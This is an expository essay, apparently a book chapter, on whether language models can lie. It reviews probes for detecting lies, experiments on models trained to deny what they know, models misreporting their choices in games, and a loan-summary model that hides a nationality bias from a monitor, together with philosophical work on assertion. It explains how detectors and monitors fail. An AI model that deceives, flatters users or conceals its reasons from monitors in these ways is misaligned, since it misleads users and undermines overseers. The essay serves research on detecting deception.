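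A more useful experiment would keep the speaker's words the same and change the evidence around them. A model could judge Ana's statement "The museum is open" alone, then with the fact that the museum is closed, and then with a text in which Ana told her sister it was closed. A judge who understands lying should become somewhat more suspicious on learning of the closure, since Ana might be lying or mistaken, and much more suspicious on reading the text, because it shows what she believed. If the text doesn't change the model's judgment once it knows the museum is closed, the model is judging whether Ana was right, not whether she was honest.

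## Whether a model registers that its own statement is false

Unlike Ben, who can't see Ana's thoughts, researchers can record a model's activations while it produces a statement. They hope to find a sign that the statement conflicts with what the model believes, because that conflict separates Ana's lie from her honest mistake.

Asking a model afterwards whether it lied is a poor test of whether it registered the falsehood at the time. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then later asks for the number. Suppose the model always takes its highest-scoring token until that last question, then draws its answer at random. Every round is identical up to the question, but the answers vary, so the model can't already have settled on the number it reports. The question "Did you lie?" also gives the model new text to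 process, so its answer may reflect its state after the question rather than its state when it made the original statement.

### How to train a probe

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes how researchers usually train a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. They collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They run each statement through the model and record the activations for the last word, usually in one of the later layers. Information in these models flows only forwards, so the activations for the last word can reflect the whole statement. The probe receives these activations without the statement itself, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe, but not the model, so that this number moves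 towards 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. The researchers then test the probe on new statements, preferably about a different subject.

A simpler kind of probe needs only averages. To build one for lies, researchers average the activations over a set of lies, do the same for a set of honest statements, and subtract:

d = h̄_lie − h̄_honest

score(h) = (h · d) / ‖d‖

Here h is the list of activations for a new statement, h̄ is the average of the activations over one set, and ‖d‖ is the length of d. The difference d is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the new statement's activations lie along it.

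Suppose each statement produced only two activations. If lies average (4, 1) and honest statements average (1, 5), then d is (3, −4) and its length is 5. The average lie scores (4 × 3 − 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.6, and the average honest statement scores (1 × 3 − 5 × 4) / 5 = −3.4. A new statement with activations (3, 2) scores 0.2, which is closer to the average lie's score. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but the calculation is the same.

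This method finds whatever separates the two sets, which may not be lying. If the lies are shorter, the direction could measure length instead.

Even a perfect probe for true and false statements would not show whether a model registers that its own statement is false. Suppose the probe shows that a model treats "The museum is open" as false, and the model tells Ben that the museum is open. A researcher can compare these two facts and see the mismatch, but the model may not represent the mismatch internally.

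### Four requirements for a belief

A model's statement can conflict with its beliefs only if it has beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that an internal state should meet before we call it a belief. The requirements are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the state usually matches the facts on questions where we expect the model to be right, such as whether Paris is in France. Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. But researchers can only check accuracy on settled questions, where truth coincides with other properties. A probe might respond to whether most Westerners believe a statement, or whether it is easy to verify online, and still get nearly every answer right.

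A coherent state assigns opposite truth values to "The museum is open" and "The museum is not open". It assigns the same truth value to "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", because they describe the same situation. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent system shouldn't treat both "even" and "odd" as true. Coherence isn't enough to show that a state tracks truth, since the statements in a consistent novel are coherent too.

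Uniformity requires that the same method of reading a model's internal state work for statements about cities, numbers and people. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this requirement mainly on practical grounds. A model that tracked the truth separately in each subject would still have beliefs in a sense, but we couldn't use a method learned on one subject to read its beliefs about another.

Use means that the state helps determine the model's output, as a belief would. Suppose someone about to walk in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model switches to the newspaper, it was probably using that belief.

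It is harder to test whether a model uses a belief when the model might be lying. Ana's belief that the museum is closed leads her to tell Ben that it is open. Someone who didn't know what she wanted couldn't predict her statement from her belief. Predicting a model's statement from its belief would likewise require knowing its goal.

### The trouble with "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that probes could recognize true statements on subjects absent from their training. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for the model LLaMA 30B, with similar success, but the probes gave badly incoherent results on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

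| Test | Accuracy across three layers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scientific facts | 81% to 83% |
| Negated facts, after training on ordinary statements about other subjects | 37% to 41% |
| Negated facts, after further training on the ordinary facts and on negated statements about companies | 53% to 60% |

Guessing would score about 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would score about 18% on the negated facts, because nearly every verdict it got right before would now be wrong. The probes trained only on ordinary statements scored between these two figures, so they were probably responding partly to whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together. The probes with further training beat guessing by at most about 10 points, so adding "not" to the sentence about Ana and the notice on the door would probably mislead them too.

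The probes failed on the negated sentences, but LLaMA may still have represented those sentences correctly in some way that the probes' training didn't find.

Later work supports that possibility. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four requirements. Large models did well on accuracy, and altering their activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. Single attention heads, which pass information between tokens, gave particularly encouraging results. They conclude that models can have beliefs on some philosophical accounts, including functionalist ones, which define a belief by what it does.

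The moderate result on coherence matters for lying because a model that treats both "The museum is open" and "The museum is not open" as true has no definite belief about the museum for its statement to contradict. We could then say that it told Ben something false, but not that it lied. Inconsistency is less of a problem if it occurs mainly in complicated sentences, since people are inconsistent too.

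### The same words, true and false

Ana's belief about the museum is only part of what makes her a liar. To test whether a model's activations distinguish her lie from an honest statement, researchers need lies and honest statements that use the same words. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found such examples in Liars' Bench, a large collection of models' lies and honest replies.

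In one part of the collection, a model is given a hazardous question with four possible answers and asked only whether it knows the answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model denies knowing an answer that it has otherwise shown it knows. For Llama 3.3 70B, this part contains 139 lies, of which 125 are denials of knowledge, and 2,000 honest replies, of which only 135 are denials.

This makes the lies easy to pick out without looking inside the model. Imagine a detector that flags every reply amounting to "I don't know" and nothing else. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest reply, with a tie counting as half. For a detector that only answers yes or no, that works out as:

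AUROC = ½ × (share of lies flagged + share of honest replies not flagged)

= ½ × (125/139 + 1,865/2,000) ≈ 0.916

A probe could therefore score above 0.9 on this dataset by learning to recognize one kind of sentence. Al Zami and colleagues removed that clue by keeping only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest replies.

The lies and honest replies answer different questions, so their activations differ in ways unrelated to lying, and a probe using a random direction may separate them somewhat by luck. Of 1,000 random directions, 97.5% scored 0.733 or less. A direction has to score above 0.733, not just above 0.5, to be of interest.

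The researchers built one group of directions by having the model answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and an expert feigning ignorance, and as honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a genuine novice. They subtracted the average activations for the honest characters from those for the deceptive ones. The direction built from the most characters scored 0.912 on the full dataset but only 0.721 on the identical replies. Another, built from characters who deny what they know, detected people saying "I don't know" whether or not they were lying. It flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials.

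The researchers built another direction without using any lies the model had written. They took 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, about unrecorded details of real places. After every question, they inserted the same scripted denial, in two versions. They then subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. Since both sets of questions had the same denials, the wording of the denials couldn't account for the difference. This "knowledge direction" scored 0.793 on the identical replies.

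They repeated the test on three other models:

| Identical replies (AUROC) | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score to beat, from random directions | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.584 | 0.622 |
| Best main role-play direction | 0.721 | 0.784 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.602 | 0.585 |

The knowledge direction worked on Llama and Mistral, barely worked on Qwen and failed on Gemma. The role-play directions mostly failed, except for one on Mistral. The Gemma result is the least certain because it is based on only 34 lies and the replies share only their opening sentence.

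Even the successful results have two limitations. On Llama, an ordinary probe trained on statements made under honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.779, not significantly different from the knowledge direction's score. The knowledge direction might also partly reflect what a question is about, because a program that read only the text could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones 95% of the time. A second set of questions, matched more closely in pairs, gave almost the same direction, but the program could still tell the two types apart 86% of the time.

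A deeper limit of the same-words test is that, among replies that all read "I do not know the answer", a reply is a lie exactly when the model knows the answer. A direction that tracks only knowledge will therefore separate lies from honest replies, even if nothing in the model compares that knowledge with what it says. In the full dataset, most honest replies come from a model that truthfully says it knows the answer, so such a direction should rate them highly too. The tested direction seems to do this. When the researchers removed the part of it that responds to the wording of denials, its score on the full dataset fell from 0.865 to 0.349, which means that it ranked honest replies above lies. The test is therefore good evidence that some models' activations carry information about what the models know, but weak evidence that the activations mark a mismatch between that knowledge and what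 the models say.

### Models trained to say false things

One way to look for the mismatch itself is to compare a model that lies with one that is merely wrong. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tried this with GPT-2, a very small and old model. He trained one copy to answer questions correctly, but to give wrong answers when a trigger word appeared. He trained another to give only the wrong answers. The first copy was meant to resemble Ana when she lies, and the second Ana when she has misread the timetable.

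Nyoma measured the share of structure in each set of activations that lay outside the set's eight strongest patterns. In the smaller version of GPT-2, the figure was 0.165 for the lies, 0.077 for the same wrong answers from the second copy, and 0.076 for correct answers. He interprets the higher figure for the lies as a sign of conflict between the lie and the correct answer the model had learned.

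The comparison is a good idea, but other explanations fit the results. Only the lies followed a trigger word, and only the first copy had learned two conflicting answers to each question. Either difference could make the activations more complicated. The second copy may also have learned some of the correct answers before Nyoma trained it to give wrong ones, in which case it wasn't simply mistaken. He found a similar pattern when larger models told lies in a role-play, but there the instructions for lies and honest answers differed.

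It is hard to know what a model believes after it has been trained to say something false. *Did you lie?* gives the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model might still represent the sky as blue, it might have come to represent it as green, or it might have learned a reflex that doesn't involve the colour of the sky. It would be lying only in the first case. The researchers examined seven families of models that others had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they denied.

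They therefore trained 13 new models and checked their beliefs in other ways. One model had learned to treat its user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When it translated "I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form of the verb. When the user asked directly, it wrote in its reasoning that the user was female but denied in its reply having any such information. Like the text in which Ana tells her sister that the museum is closed, the translation reveals a belief that the speaker has no reason to hide at that point.

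On these 13 models, three detectors that relied on activations or on the probabilities of follow-up answers had median accuracies of 50% to 65%, weighting lies and honest replies equally. When a prompt told the original models to lie, the same detectors had reached 81% to 85%. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 82% on the 13 models, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reported that larger probes can often distinguish a true denial from a false one when the wording is identical.

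A model may have the information even when detectors perform poorly. The model that translated into the feminine clearly had information about the user's gender and used it, regardless of how the detectors classified its denial. More flexible probes may find such information where simple ones can't. But the more a probe can compute, the weaker its success is as evidence of what the model had already computed.

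### One concept of lying or several

People use the word "lie" for Ana's remark about the museum, a forged expense claim and a flatterer's praise. A model might have a single internal marker for all three or a separate one for each.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for both in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of statement, about definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction. A probe trained on one kind generally worked well on the others, including statements such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true in a novel but not in the world. The common signal may therefore track whether a statement is correct in its context, which isn't quite the same as whether the model believes it.

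The probes scored about 0.55, little better than guessing, on what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lies. The researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again, adding that the user favoured a different answer and had, for example, a doctorate in mathematics. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as lying.

The model may not have been lying when it changed its answer to agree with an expert. It could have changed its mind, as a student often does when a mathematician disagrees with her. If some of these cases were sincere changes of belief, a probe for lying should not flag them. The probes also did poorly on statements that the model made while pretending to be dishonest, but the researchers counted true statements as lies in those cases because the user expected falsehoods. On the traditional definition, a speaker who says what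 she believes isn't lying, so this failure is weak evidence against the probes.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on every kind of statement at once, and it classified between 85% and 100% of statements correctly, depending on the kind. They then removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained another probe on what was left, repeating the process to find several general directions. After removing all of these, they found other directions that each worked for one kind of statement but performed close to chance on the rest. They conclude that both general and specific directions exist.

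A direction in a model's activations that detects many kinds of lie doesn't have to correspond to a general concept of lying. A doctor could add a patient's temperature to a measure of ankle swelling and get one number that picks out both flu and sprains, though the two are unrelated. A probe trained on many kinds of lie can combine separate signals for different kinds in the same way. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

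Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared cases in which Llama 3.1 70B was instructed to deceive, which may be closer to acting than to lying, with cases in which it only had an incentive to deceive. He built a direction for each and measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was 0.52 for made-up claims and 0.44 for omissions, versus about 0.01 for unrelated directions, so the two settings have something in common but also differ a good deal.

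The differences show up when a probe trained in one setting is tested in the other. A probe trained on uninstructed deception was 98% accurate on instructed deception, while the best probe trained on instructed deception was 89% accurate on the uninstructed kind. When replies had to be classified as honest, made up or an omission, a probe trained on instructed deception detected only 16% of the uninstructed fabrications. It had probably learned some features of following an instruction to deceive. "Deception" in these experiments is also often broader than lying because it includes omissions, and someone who leaves out a fact may not have said anything false.

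*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 2,000 probes. The best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over the standard probe, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. Some of the larger gain comes from choosing the probes after seeing the results. The wording of the instructions used to build a probe explained 71% of the variation in performance, so two researchers could easily find different "lying directions" in the same model.

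On present evidence, models have partly overlapping signals for different kinds of falsehood and deception, and nobody has found one that responds to all lies and nothing else. This doesn't show that a model lacks the concept of lying. People's concept combines falsity, belief and intention, and we have no reason to expect a single group of nerve cells to register all three. A more relevant gap is that these experiments mostly concern the model's own statements, so they don't show whether the signals that accompany its false statements also appear when it reads that Ana lied to Ben. We might expect them to appear if the model applied one concept to both.

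### Signals that a model may not use

A signal in a model's activations could be a by-product, like the heat from a computer. An engineer can tell from the heat how hard the computer is working, but the computer doesn't use the heat to calculate anything. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the general point that a probe can reveal that a network encodes some information, but not that the network uses it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) adds that even a signal that is easy to read may have no causal connection to the model's output.

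Researchers test whether a model uses such a direction by steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activations or subtracting it while the model writes. If the direction is how the model registers lying, steering should change whether it lies. Nyoma's attempt at this failed, even though a probe trained on one family of models could detect instructed lies in two other families with an average AUROC of 0.933. In eight attempts each, adding the direction to an honest run produced incoherent text instead of a lie, and subtracting it from a deceptive run didn't produce the truth. However, these were few attempts on small models, and a crude change can disrupt a process that does use the signal.

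Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. Steering along directions specific to one kind of statement raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average. Steering along the general direction, which best fits the idea of a single concept of truth, lowered them by about 7%. All of these effects are small, and the general direction may have done worse partly because the questions were factual and it also reflected sycophancy.

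Successful steering can also be misleading evidence that a model registers falsehood. Al Zami and colleagues tested their role-play direction on 27 scenarios in which the model had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. Adding the direction cut the disclosure rate from 48% to 20%. But the model's answers also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the direction may have changed how the model spoke rather than anything that tracks falsehood.

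Luikham's steering had much larger effects. He took the scenarios in which the model had made something up without being told to and subtracted the direction for instructed fabrication. The model became honest in 97% of them, compared with an average of 35% for random directions. These fabrications are easily disrupted, since even random directions stopped many of them, but that doesn't explain the 62-point difference.

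That direction came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its reply. At the same point, a probe trained on uninstructed deception was only 53% accurate at predicting whether the model would deceive. Probes worked much better on activations from the reply itself, but directions from the reply were worse for steering. The steering may therefore have changed the model's readiness to deceive, while the probes detected a signal that appears only once the model has started making the false statement. That signal comes closer to registering that the statement is false, but there is less evidence that the model uses it.

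## Whether a language model can be sincere

Even if researchers found a signal in a model's activations that appears whenever its output contradicts its apparent beliefs, that output would be a lie only if the model had beliefs and had asserted something. A stopped clock shows the wrong time, but it is not lying, because it can neither assert nor believe anything. Philosophers disagree about whether language models can do either. It is a separate question whether a model would have to be capable of sincerity to understand it.

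### Belief, intention and commitment

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, to assert something is to claim that it is the case. Speaking the words isn't enough, because someone might say "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" only to test a microphone. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives this example and reviews what else philosophers have thought an assertion needs.

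One requirement for asserting something is that the speaker be able to believe or disbelieve it. She doesn't have to believe it, since liars assert things they don't believe. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams tied assertion to deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. Ana could have told Ben what she believed about the museum, and she decided not to.

Ana must also have certain intentions. On Paul Grice's 1957 account, she must intend Ben to believe that the museum is open, to recognize that she intends this, and to believe it partly because he recognizes her intention. If she had instead left a forged timetable where he would find it, she would have had only the first intention and would have deceived him without asserting anything.

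The last requirement is commitment. When a speaker asserts something, other people can expect her to defend it with reasons, not to contradict it a moment later, and to take it back if it turns out to be wrong. When Ben returns from the locked door, he can hold Ana to her statement, "The museum is open." If she had told him only that she saw people going in, she could reply that she never said it was open.

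### The view that models assert nothing

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan cautions against saying that a language model "believes" things. We normally use the word for creatures that can check their beliefs against a world they share with us, while a bare model only produces likely continuations of text. He and his colleagues prefer to describe a chatbot as playing a character. On this view, "I believe the museum is open" is a line that suits the character of a helpful assistant. The museum story in which Ana is on stage comes closest to this case.

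The comparison with acting explains how a model could produce "I believe" without believing anything, but it doesn't show that nobody is deceived. A stage line is harmless because the audience knows it is watching a play. If an actor dressed as a museum guide stood in the street and falsely told Ben that the museum was open, Ben could rightly complain. Many chatbot users likewise don't think of the conversation as a performance.

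Justin Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, reaches a similar conclusion by another route:

1. Language models can't learn or understand causal relations.
2. A theory of mind is a causal theory, about how beliefs and desires produce behaviour.
3. Therefore, language models have no theory of mind.
4. Nothing can perform speech acts, such as asserting or promising, without a theory of mind.
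5. Therefore, language models can't perform speech acts.

The first premise looks doubtful now that GPT-5 has outperformed people at creating false beliefs in simulated characters, a task that requires predicting the effects of one's own interventions. The fourth premise may set too high a standard. Williams and Bayne note that adults often rely on crude shortcuts instead of working out what their listeners think, and it is unclear whether children under three can work this out at all.

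Williams and Bayne also give three reasons to take assertion by chatbots seriously. First, informing people is arguably part of a chatbot's function, since people would stop using chatbots that weren't accurate often enough. Second, we object to a false sentence in an answer to a factual question but not in a requested short story, and the objection makes sense only if the answer presented the sentence as fact. Third, chatbots behave rather like speakers who have committed themselves to what they said. Unlike a thermometer, they defend and explain earlier claims, and withdraw them when challenged.

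Several philosophers have looked for a position in between. One proposal is that a chatbot speaks for someone else, as an eight-year-old girl does when her father sends her to the shop for flour. If that were right, we should ask whether the person or organization it speaks for is sincere, but it is hard to identify who that is. Green and Michel (2022) argue in *What Might Machines Mean?* that artificial speakers can perform speech acts under certain conditions, and one of their cases is a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department takes responsibility for those fines, but nobody at an AI company decided what its chatbot would tell Ben about the museum or endorsed every answer in advance.

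Fintan Mallory suggests instead that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe, like children pretending that a cardboard box is a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, the only real difference between a chatbot and a calculator is that the chatbot is better suited to make-believe.

Their own proposal starts with the example of a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" She may only half understand the word and has little idea of what her listener knows, but she is doing something close to what her older brother does when he asserts that he went to the zoo. They call this proto-assertion and think chatbots do something comparable, though with different strengths and weaknesses. Marsili similarly holds that machine utterances satisfy some conceptions of assertion better than others, but Green and Michel doubt that being a speech act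 comes in degrees.

The idea of proto-assertion fits the evidence better than a flat yes or no, but it means there could be no fact about whether some chatbot outputs are sincere. Similarly, if a toddler says "Zoo!" after a day at home, there may be no fact about whether she is lying, confused or playing.

### Speaking without regard to truth

In his essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described speech that is neither honest nor a lie. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to steer people away from it, but a student who hasn't done the reading may write an essay that sounds well informed without caring which of its sentences are true. Frankfurt writes, in a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, that such a person "may not deceive us, or even intend to do so" about the facts, but that he misrepresents what he is up to.

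Since 2024 some philosophers have argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense. They say that developers design a model to produce text that resembles human writing, not to represent the world, so it produces text without regard for truth, even when the text is true. In their view, "lie" and "hallucination" are both the wrong words for its errors, because they imply some concern with how things are. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit but more tentative about whether it produces hard bullshit.

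The argument fits a model trained only to predict text much better than it fits an assistant. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that a purely predictive model's outputs don't have the function of describing the world, but that further training for correctness may give them that function. Williams and Bayne cite experiments in which researchers made a model treat false statements as true by shifting its activations along a direction that tracked truth. Output that depends on an internal state that tracks truth differs from the student's essay, whose sentences would be the same whatever the facts were.

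The word "indifferent" is also a problem. We call the student indifferent to truth because he could have cared about it. Dice don't care about truth either, but a throw of the dice isn't bullshit. If soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth, then a parrot produces it too, and the label tells us little about language models in particular. If it also requires that the speaker could have cared, then applying the label to models requires showing that they can care about truth, which is the question the soft version was meant to avoid.

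The label does suit some outputs. In Shkolnikov's game, a model reports a secret number, though nothing inside it had determined that number beforehand. The model has no belief about which number it chose, so "I chose seven" can be neither a lie nor sincere. But even a model that produced only such statements might understand lying, just as a student who bluffs through an essay knows what a lie is.

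### Deceiving without intending to

Some researchers avoid the question of intention by defining deception by its effects. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, by Zhan, Xu and colleagues, examines what they call banal deception, in which people form false beliefs because of the setting and their own habits of thought, although the machine does not aim to deceive them and has no idea what they think. In their survey of 220 people, the kinds of deceptive information users most often reported from ChatGPT were oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated ones (42%).

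This is a reasonable way to study harm to users, but it abandons the distinction between deception and error. If Ana gives Ben an outdated answer because she has read last week's timetable, she has made an error without deceiving him.

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) uses a narrower definition, adapted from research on animals. A model's output is deceptive if it contradicts information available to the model and a trusting, rational recipient who acted on the output would help the model achieve its instructed goal. The definition leaves out intention because researchers haven't established whether it is useful to attribute intentions to models.

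Researchers tested 18 models on simple two-player games. In the main version, the model chose A or B, then wrote a message to the other player, who chose last. One player's gain was the other's loss, so a model that had chosen A could benefit by writing that it had chosen B. The researchers then changed the game so that a false message would be less useful or useless. In one variant, both players did best by cooperating. In another, nobody could win any points, and in a third, the other player chose before the model wrote its message. The researchers ran each condition 144 times and never told a model to deceive.

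Every model misreported its choice in at least some conditions. Misreporting was generally more common when the model could gain from it, and models that did better on reasoning tests tended to misreport more often. The models included GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 family, which are now old.

The models' sensitivity to payoffs counts against the simplest explanation, that they have a fixed habit of writing the opposite of what they have chosen. It doesn't show that they represented what the other player would believe. Smith and colleagues describe how hard this is to establish. In one example, a model summarizes loan applications for a second model, which decides on them. Training rewarded the first model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language,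 which the monitor didn't penalize. It may have been concealing its reasons, or it may just have acquired a habit of describing some applicants more harshly.

Smith and colleagues contrast such habits with the bluff of a poker player, who would bet differently if she thought her opponent was going to call. A stick insect is at the other extreme, because its body misleads predators whatever it does. It deceives in the functional sense, but it isn't insincere, because its appearance doesn't misrepresent anything it believes. Ben can use a functional account to decide whether to be wary of a model's answers, but not to tell whether the model was sincere, because the account leaves out what the model believes.

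### Belief as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. He called treating a system this way "taking the intentional stance". It lets us attribute beliefs without looking for sentences written inside a mind. A programmer takes this stance when she says that a chatbot "thinks" she is using a different software tool and gets better code by correcting it.

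Smith and colleagues use this approach, in which we can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions from the other two. A hungry dog that trots to the cupboard, for example, probably believes there is food in it. The researchers explain why the method works less well for language models than for animals or people.

We have a good idea of what animals want, mainly food, safety and mates. Nobody knows what a model wants, if it wants anything, so we have to infer both its beliefs and its aims from its behavior. If a model tells Ben that a closed museum is open, three explanations fit. It may believe that the museum is open and aim to help him. It may believe that the museum is closed and aim to mislead him. Or it may believe that the museum is closed and aim to please him, because he seems to be hoping to visit.

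A chatbot also has few actions apart from its words. Ana gives herself away by staying at home, but when a chatbot makes two contradictory statements, there may be no other behaviour that reveals which one it believes. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying models that act as well as talk, such as coding agents. If an agent reports that its program works and then begins repairing it, the repair is the same kind of evidence as Ana's behaviour.

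The most serious difficulty is telling whether a change of context has altered what a model seems to believe or given it a part to play, since the two look much the same from outside. One test of honesty casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. The agent has learned of a security incident, and the President arrives to ask whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, and described the agent's rigid posture and the adrenaline in his veins, as a novelist would. The test would score this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was really in the situation. When they asked several Google models whether prompts like this one were likely to occur in real use, the larger and newer models mostly rated them unrealistic. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher when asked who would write such a prompt.

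In another experiment, Smith and colleagues began the conversation by telling Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. It was then very hard to get Gemini to identify itself correctly without strong evidence or prompts like those people use to get a model to break its rules. By contrast, after the secret service prompt and others like it, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. Smith and colleagues conclude that these other prompts gave Gemini a role, while the Qwen prompt changed what it believed about itself, which would make its claim to be Qwen a sincere mistake.

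The researchers considered whether Gemini was only obeying its instructions, but rejected this explanation because "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. That difference isn't decisive, because an instruction to pretend implies that the pretence can end. An obedient model with unchanged beliefs might also drop the role more readily when told to pretend. The experiment shows how hard it is to tell a change of belief from a performance, even when researchers can rewrite the prompt as often as they like.

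Work from 2026 adds to the doubt about stable beliefs. Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence in models' internal representations of truth, and Shkolnikov's secret number example shows that a model may report a choice it never made. Floridi and colleagues go further. They cite a 2025 study by Amir Zur and colleagues that treats a model's reasoning as a path through many possible continuations, and infer that a model has no stable belief, only an ability to move among these branches. This inference is too strong. A model that names a different secret number on every branch had not settled on one, but if it says on every branch that the museum is closed on Mondays, however the user asks and whatever role it is playing, it has about as stable a belief as the intentional stance could reveal.

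People's beliefs aren't always clear-cut either. Williams and Bayne mention delusions and self-deception, where neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't" seems quite right, and they suspect that models' states are also in-between cases. They also see hints of something like intention in models. Eric Todd and colleagues found internal states that represent a task, such as translating into Spanish, and could start or interrupt the task by altering those states.

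Dennett's approach faces an older objection. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a suitable reply to every possible conversation and looks up the right one. We could predict its replies by treating it as a speaker with beliefs, but most of us would hesitate to call it sincere. Nobody could build such a machine, and language models don't work that way. But the example suggests that sincerity depends partly on how a system produces its words, so predicting its replies successfully wouldn't be enough to show that it is sincere.

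### What people say about a lying robot

Ordinary speakers seem less hesitant than philosophers. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) told 333 Americans about Ken, a hotel receptionist described to some as an experienced employee and to others as an advanced robot. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to see anyone, so he tells a guest who asks to speak to her that she is not in the hotel. In one version she is in her office, but in the other she has gone out without Ken's knowledge, which makes his reply accidentally true.

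| Share answering yes | Human, false reply | Robot, false reply | Human, true reply | Robot, true reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Ken lie? | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Did he intend to deceive the guest? | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| Did he actually deceive the guest? | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

Kneer gives the figures in the first row, and the other two rows follow from the statistical model he reports. The difference between 75% and 64% could be due to chance, but the one between 97% and 78% is too large for that. Volunteers also rated how much blame Ken deserved on a scale of 1 to 7. They blamed the robot about as much as the human, and blamed both less when the reply happened to be true.

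In these results, people applied the word "lie" to the robot by much the same standard as to the human, including when the statement was true by accident. If the word's ordinary meaning excluded machines, they would have refused to apply it to the robot.

The results are much less informative about whether machines have beliefs, because the volunteers were told what Ken "knows" and "thinks", and that the robot could make its own decisions. The story never mentioned an intention to deceive, so the volunteers had to infer it, but they inferred it from a belief they had been given. People can agree on what would make a machine's statement a lie and still need evidence of what the machine believes.

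People also vary in how willing they are to attribute mental states to machines. In one study Kneer cites, volunteers had the option of saying that a machine had "knowledge" only in a manner of speaking, but most didn't take it. In another, people accepted that a machine's painting was art but denied that the machine had wanted to paint it. People might therefore judge a chatbot that gets a date wrong differently from Ken.

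### Whether a speaker has to be accountable

The volunteers blamed the robot, but it isn't obvious that blame could matter to it. Butlin and Viebahn think this prevents current models from asserting anything. In their view, an asserter must be open to sanction, which means that others keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it. People do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and some chatbots may be sensitive to this, since human ratings shape them during training.

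To show why the third condition is needed, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, but we wouldn't say that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it. Unlike Ana, who has something to lose if Ben stops trusting her, the thermometer has nothing at stake. They suggest that a machine would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have anything to lose.

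Williams and Bayne reply that losing credibility isn't bad for a toddler in any robust sense either, although we correct her and she learns from it. They take the mixed result as more evidence for proto-assertion. Their reply seems fair but incomplete, because a toddler has other interests and will soon care whether people believe her, and neither is guaranteed for a model.

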